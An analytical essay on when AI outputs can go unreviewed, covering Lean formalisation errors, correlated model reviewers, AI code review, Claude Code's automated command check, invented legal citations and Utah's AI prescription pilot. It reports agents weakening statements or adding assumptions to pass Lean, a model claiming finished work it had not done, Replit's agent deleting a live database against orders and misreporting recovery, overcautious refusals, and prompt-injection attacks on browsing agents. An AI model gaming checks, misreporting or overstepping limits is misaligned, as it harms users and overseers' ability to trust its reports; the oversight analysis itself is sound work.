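In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, problem 124 from a website that lists the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle found a proof in Lean within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev's belief that the formal version was faithful to the problem on the website. But Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had omitted a key condition in some of his papers, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Thomas Bloom, who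 runs the website, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the proof correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source.

Aristotle had satisfied the literal instruction, but probably not what Erdős meant. Comparing the Lean statement with the website wouldn't have revealed the difference, because the condition was missing from both. Someone had to know the mathematics well enough to notice that the problem was suspiciously easy. Bloom had already done a lot of similar work for the website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

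### How often formal statements miss the meaning

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 university-level statements into Lean without proving them. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 198 of them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro then graded these translations, and both gave high marks to only 131. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and judged 54 wrong, so at least 27% of the well-formed translations had the wrong meaning.

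The two graders were models, and people checked only a sample of the translations that both accepted. One error was in translating the statement that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions, but it doesn't contain the identity.

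Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent write well-formed translations, but it also created a new risk. An agent that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. When the agent had no other tools, the messages raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203, but the number of these that failed the graders' test also rose, from 9 to 76.

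Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed Lean for 94% and 96% of the statements without tools. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but when two models reviewed those 54, they classified only four as real errors. The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

Whole research papers are harder to translate into Lean, because an assumption may appear many pages before the theorem that needs it. In *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, including the proofs. Experts judged 473 of 494 items faithful. The other 21 were all in projects that Lean had accepted with complete proofs, and in one paper they made up 6 of 24 items. After repeatedly failing to prove a statement, the agents could add assumptions to it. This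 was legitimate when the paper made the assumption elsewhere, but in one case the agents assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to derive.

A Lean file can also prove less than readers expect. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper has Lean code could easily assume so.

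*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary statements are hard to translate. The paper also argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match OpenAI's written proof. A mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still shows that the theorem is true.

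### Tests cover the cases someone thought of

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so developers rely on tests with chosen inputs. Suppose an agent writes a program that frees up disk space by deleting every backup more than thirty days old:

| Situation | Tested? | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server has copies that are 5 and 45 days old | Yes | Deletes the older copy |
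| A server has only copies from the past week | Yes | Deletes nothing |
| A server's backups stopped two months ago | No | Deletes every copy |

The program passes both tests and then destroys the only backups of the server that needs them most. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the fault.

If an audit finds 300 outputs all correct, that supports an error rate below 1%, because the audit's cases are a random sample of real work. Passing 300 tests doesn't support the same conclusion, because developers choose test cases from the situations they have thought of. If the same agent writes the program and the tests, it will probably overlook the same situations in both. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

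Developers can cover more situations by stating a general rule, such as "every server still has at least one backup afterwards". Software can then generate thousands of random situations and look for a violation, or someone can try to prove that the program never breaks the rule. Either method could catch the fault in the deletion program. But this rule wouldn't protect last year's accounts, because that server has newer backups that don't contain them. A rule that no file may lose its last copy would protect them. Somebody has to think of each rule before it can be checked, although checking either one is easy.

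### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Reports and contracts often have neither tests nor a formal statement, but a second model can still read them. Suppose two model reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors. The share that both miss is

*m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and if they always miss the same errors they miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

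Zhang and colleagues warn that different models make correlated errors, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. In their study, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Much of that agreement is expected because most of those translations were right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of a reviewer. In Jarmak's extreme example, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time but catch no errors.

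The detection rates in this study were still high. An expert checked 70 of the 131 translations that both graders had accepted and found three wrong, or about 4%. If the same share of all 131 were wrong, the graders missed about six errors. They caught 54, so they detected roughly nine in ten errors. This estimate depends on only three errors, so the true detection rate could be noticeably lower.

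Zhang and colleagues also tested newer reviewers on 57 translations that people had judged wrong and 12 that people had judged right:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 57) | False alarms (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 46 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, after discussion | 47 | 4 |
| Either of the two raises an objection | 54 | 7 |

Adding a second reviewer barely helped when the two had to agree on one verdict, because they nearly always settled on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Counting every objection caught more errors but raised more false alarms. These rates may also be too favourable. GPT-5.2 had already rejected all 69 translations, so the test left out the errors it had missed, which other models may be more likely to miss too.

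A model might also accept too much of its own work. Here, GPT-5.2 rejected 64 of the 67 translations that failed the graders' test, even though an agent running on GPT-5.2 wrote them. But the graders had a clear rubric and a short text to compare, and a model could be more lenient with an essay. A model that rejects most bad work can still miss an error if it repeats the misunderstanding that caused it. According to Novaknown, other instances of the same models reviewed Anthropic's ETH proof and compared it with the paper. The kernel would catch an invalid proof step that those instances all missed, but not a mistake in their comparison.

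False alarms become a larger problem as the reviewed model improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its flags are right. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so 8% of its flags are right.

Such a reviewer can still save people a lot of reading. Assume that human review costs $10 per output and catches 40% of errors. At a 1% error rate, reading all 1,000 outputs pays only if an error costs more than $2,500. Reading just the 108 flagged outputs pays if an error costs more than $300. The other 892 contain one error, so reading them pays only if an error costs more than about $22,000. A second model can therefore replace most human review here, provided it catches 90% of errors.

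Measuring that detection rate requires many known errors. Jarmak points out that a random sample of 100 outputs might contain only two defects, so missing one would change the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Planted errors would give a steadier estimate, if they resemble real ones.

Neither a second model nor a human reviewer can catch a misreading that fits the words if they have only the written request, even if the second model's errors are independent of the first's. Giving the reviewer other evidence, such as the user's earlier messages or the server's logs, may help more than adding another reviewer. A person can also catch some mistakes that a model misses, since human and model errors overlapped only partly in the experiment by Shi, Christ and colleagues.

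### Reviewing the specification instead

With an automatic check, people review the specification instead of the output. This saves the most work when the specification is short and easy to judge. The Riemann Hypothesis is close to ideal because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so no model could weaken it to make the proof easier. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. The communities certified the result one day after its release.

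Other specifications are much longer. Xena discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

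A specification takes time to check, but it can then be used to check many outputs. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 open problems for models to prove or disprove in Lean, and the same formal statements are used to grade every model. If an expert needs ten hours to check a specification and would need twenty minutes to review each output, the specification saves time after 30 outputs. However, a mistake in it affects every output that passes, so it deserves more careful review than any single output would.

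The rule that no file may lose its last copy is one line long, applies to every server, and makes sense to people who can't program. But a user who wants her inbox sorted once would have to write down which senders matter to her and what counts as urgent, and by then she could have sorted much of it herself.

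## Where do people already use model outputs without review, and with what results?

Some organisations have already stopped reading much of what models produce, even though few of the tasks people give models can be specified as briefly as a theorem. Software companies have gone furthest. Courts require human review, but it often doesn't happen. Utah has set conditions under which an AI system could renew prescriptions without a doctor reading each one.

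### Code that nobody reads before merging

Developers propose changes to a program in pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that output should double with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

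Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. Human reviews also became less detailed, as the share of changes that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

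He and colleagues attribute the decline to the volume of work outgrowing what reviewers could handle, not to measurements showing that the error rate was low enough.

Even so, quality didn't visibly drop sharply. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain later, so the measures rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

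The company also had unusually good conditions. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, and the gains were concentrated in newer code. Developers can usually reverse a faulty change quickly by restoring the previous version, although that won't recover data the fault has already leaked or corrupted. The company itself bears much of the loss from such faults, along with the businesses that use its product.

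*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so reviewers have been reading code less closely, whether or not it was AI-assisted.

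### Commands that run without approval

A coding agent also runs commands, which can be much harder to undo than a change to the code. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to require users to approve commands one at a time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users switched on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in.

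In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these approvals with an automated check on most of its plans. The check lets safe commands through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the decision. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester met one clearly dangerous command partway through a session:

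| Who caught the dangerous command | Cases (of 1,053) |
| --- | --- |
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. That 5% is the detection rate to use in the review rule when deciding whether to keep a human reviewer in addition to the check. The testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

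Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where nothing of their own was at risk, so they may have clicked through faster than they would at work. Results from real sessions were similar. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

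People were much more alert when the agent showed them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users can easily compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas they can tell little from a single command about where the work is heading. Reviewing plans may therefore be a better use of people's attention.

The best-known failure happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

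Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's context. Jarmak distinguishes a review that just records an objection from a gate that can stop the command, and Lemkin had no gate to enforce his instruction. Anthropic describes a comparable internal case in which an automated check stopped the commands before they ran. During a long session, Claude had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

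### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers use models for legal research and drafting. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises them to verify the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. As Williams explains, the opinion accepts less checking when earlier tests of a tool give a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on its results. In principle, then, a lawyer with good enough evidence of a tool's reliability could use some of its outputs almost unread.

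Williams argues that lawyers don't yet have this evidence. Studies have measured how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how likely a lawyer was to catch them. The error rates in the tests he cites, which are now rather old, are too high to justify relaxing any check. General-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

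Some lawyers have relaxed their review of model outputs. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases that didn't exist. By the time Williams wrote in 2026, a public database had logged more than 2,293 such incidents. This count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and the database includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed.

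These failures were easy to prevent, because looking up a citation to see whether the case exists takes a minute or two. If a lawyer misses a false citation, the lawyer can be sanctioned, the client can lose the lawsuit, and the other side has to spend time discovering that the cited case doesn't exist. A court can disregard a false citation it finds before it rules, but correcting an error that has shaped a judgment may take an appeal.

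A lawyer who looked up every citation in a draft would still miss a relevant case that the draft left out. Williams mentions a New York judge who considers filings that ignore controlling decisions a major problem with AI-generated work.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the test covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Because a doctor has already decided what the patient should take, the system has to detect when that decision may no longer be safe, rather than interpret an open-ended request.

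Before the pilot, Doctronic offered evidence from a different task. Its proposal, included in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2%. These results give little evidence of how well the system spots a prescription renewal that should not go ahead, so the pilot has to supply that evidence in stages.

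In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system can send renewals directly to the pharmacist. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot was originally going to move to the second phase after 250 renewals, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own, and the office must also approve the move. The change guards against using good results with blood-pressure tablets to release antidepressants from review.

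Still, 250 cases is a small sample. Even if all 250 renewals in a group were right, they would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. That rate might be acceptable for mistakes that inconvenience a patient, but a sample this small can't rule out rare, dangerous ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing about 720 and passed about 280 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the rest, which brought the share accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. Neither doctor accepted the remaining 22 or so. Doctors also judged that the system had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, or about 87 of the 280.

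The 97% agreement rate is generous. A second doctor looked only at the renewals the first had questioned, so this step could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw the system's recommendation first, which tends to encourage agreement. Most disagreements seem to have been mild, though. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after the launch, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It also says that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

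One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would prevent some needless delays, but the system would no longer be the one the doctors had reviewed. The old agreement rate wouldn't apply to the extra approvals, which would be for cases the system would not have approved before.

All these results come from the first phase, so they don't yet show what happens when no doctor reads a renewal. Accounts of the planned second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample, while Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewal has gone out. If all 100 renewals in a 10% sample of 1,000 were right, that would only support an error rate below about 3%. If all 1,000 were right, a full review could support a rate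 below about 0.3%. However, a full review would find mistakes only after patients had their drugs.

A wrong drug is easy to stop once somebody notices, but its effects may be hard to reverse, and the patient bears that harm first. According to the office's FAQ, patients keep their right to sue, a licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself.

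In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement late and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but that answer applies only to the first phase. The state has since widened the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Some pilots now go beyond renewals, including one that lets a system diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, so it must judge a new problem instead of repeating a doctor's decision.

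### Office work, purchases and messages

Reports and analyses rarely get a final check like the one a pharmacist gives a prescription. A firm can correct a weak report until somebody acts on it. After that, whoever made the decision bears the loss. A model's benchmark scores don't show how well it does a particular firm's work, so the firm has to grade a sample of the model's reports before using others without review.

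Strangers can also attack an agent that buys things or sends messages by hiding instructions in the web pages and emails it reads, such as an order to forward the user's passwords. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks on agents that could use a browser, each tried ten times. A successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts worked on three Claude models with the automated check. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% worked with OpenAI's own automatic review and 19% without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

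If each attack is counted once, zero successes in 72 attacks would support a success rate below about 4%, and only if real attackers used similar tricks. Limits on what the agent can do therefore still matter. A user can often return an unwanted purchase, and a spending cap limits the loss. The agent has more reason to ask for approval before emailing a client, because the user can't take back an email once the client has read it. But if the agent also asks about every trivial message, she will probably end up approving 97% of the requests.

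### Where the law requires a person

New York's courts adopted a policy on AI, Part 161 of their rules, that took effect on 1 June 2026. It includes a model rule that judges may choose to apply. Williams explains that under this rule, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must review it carefully and check for themselves that it contains no invented cases. This includes people without a lawyer, who are the least able to do so. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have done this review, and a court can sanction them if they haven't. Separate guidance allows New York judges to use AI for drafting but requires them to make the judgements themselves.

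Prescriptions normally require review, but Utah has made an exception. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law otherwise bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waiver covers named companies and tasks for a limited period, and the state can end it at any time.

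The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand that a human intervene. This lets people contest an output afterward without requiring anyone to read every output first.

None of these rules specifies what share of errors a review must catch. A lawyer who skims a filing signs the same certificate as one who checks every cited authority. Williams calls this substituting process for evidence, and the criticism seems right, because requiring a review doesn't show how many errors it catches.

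### Why some cases went better

The areas differ most in what people had to show before they cut back on review:

| Use | Evidence required first | Who bears the loss | Can people undo an error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes | No set error rate reported | The company and its customers | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Agent commands | The developer's own tests | The user | Only if backups are out of the agent's reach |
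| Court filings | Earlier tests of the tool, if the lawyer checks less | The client, the other side and the lawyer | Easily before a ruling, with difficulty after |
| Prescription renewals | 250 reviewed cases per medication group and state approval | The patient, then the company and its insurer | The prescription yes, its effects not always |

The software company asked for the least evidence and still seems to have done fairly well. Automated review covered most of its changes, mistakes were usually easy to reverse, and the company that saved the time also dealt with many of the resulting faults itself. Lemkin had none of these protections when the agent deleted his data. The agent had access to the live data, and the only safeguard was a sentence in its context. He was able to undo the deletion because a copy had survived.

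Courts had no automatic check on citations, so they depended on hurried lawyers remembering to look them up. Filing software could stop most invented cases by looking up every citation before accepting a document. Lawyers could then spend their time finding the cases the draft left out.
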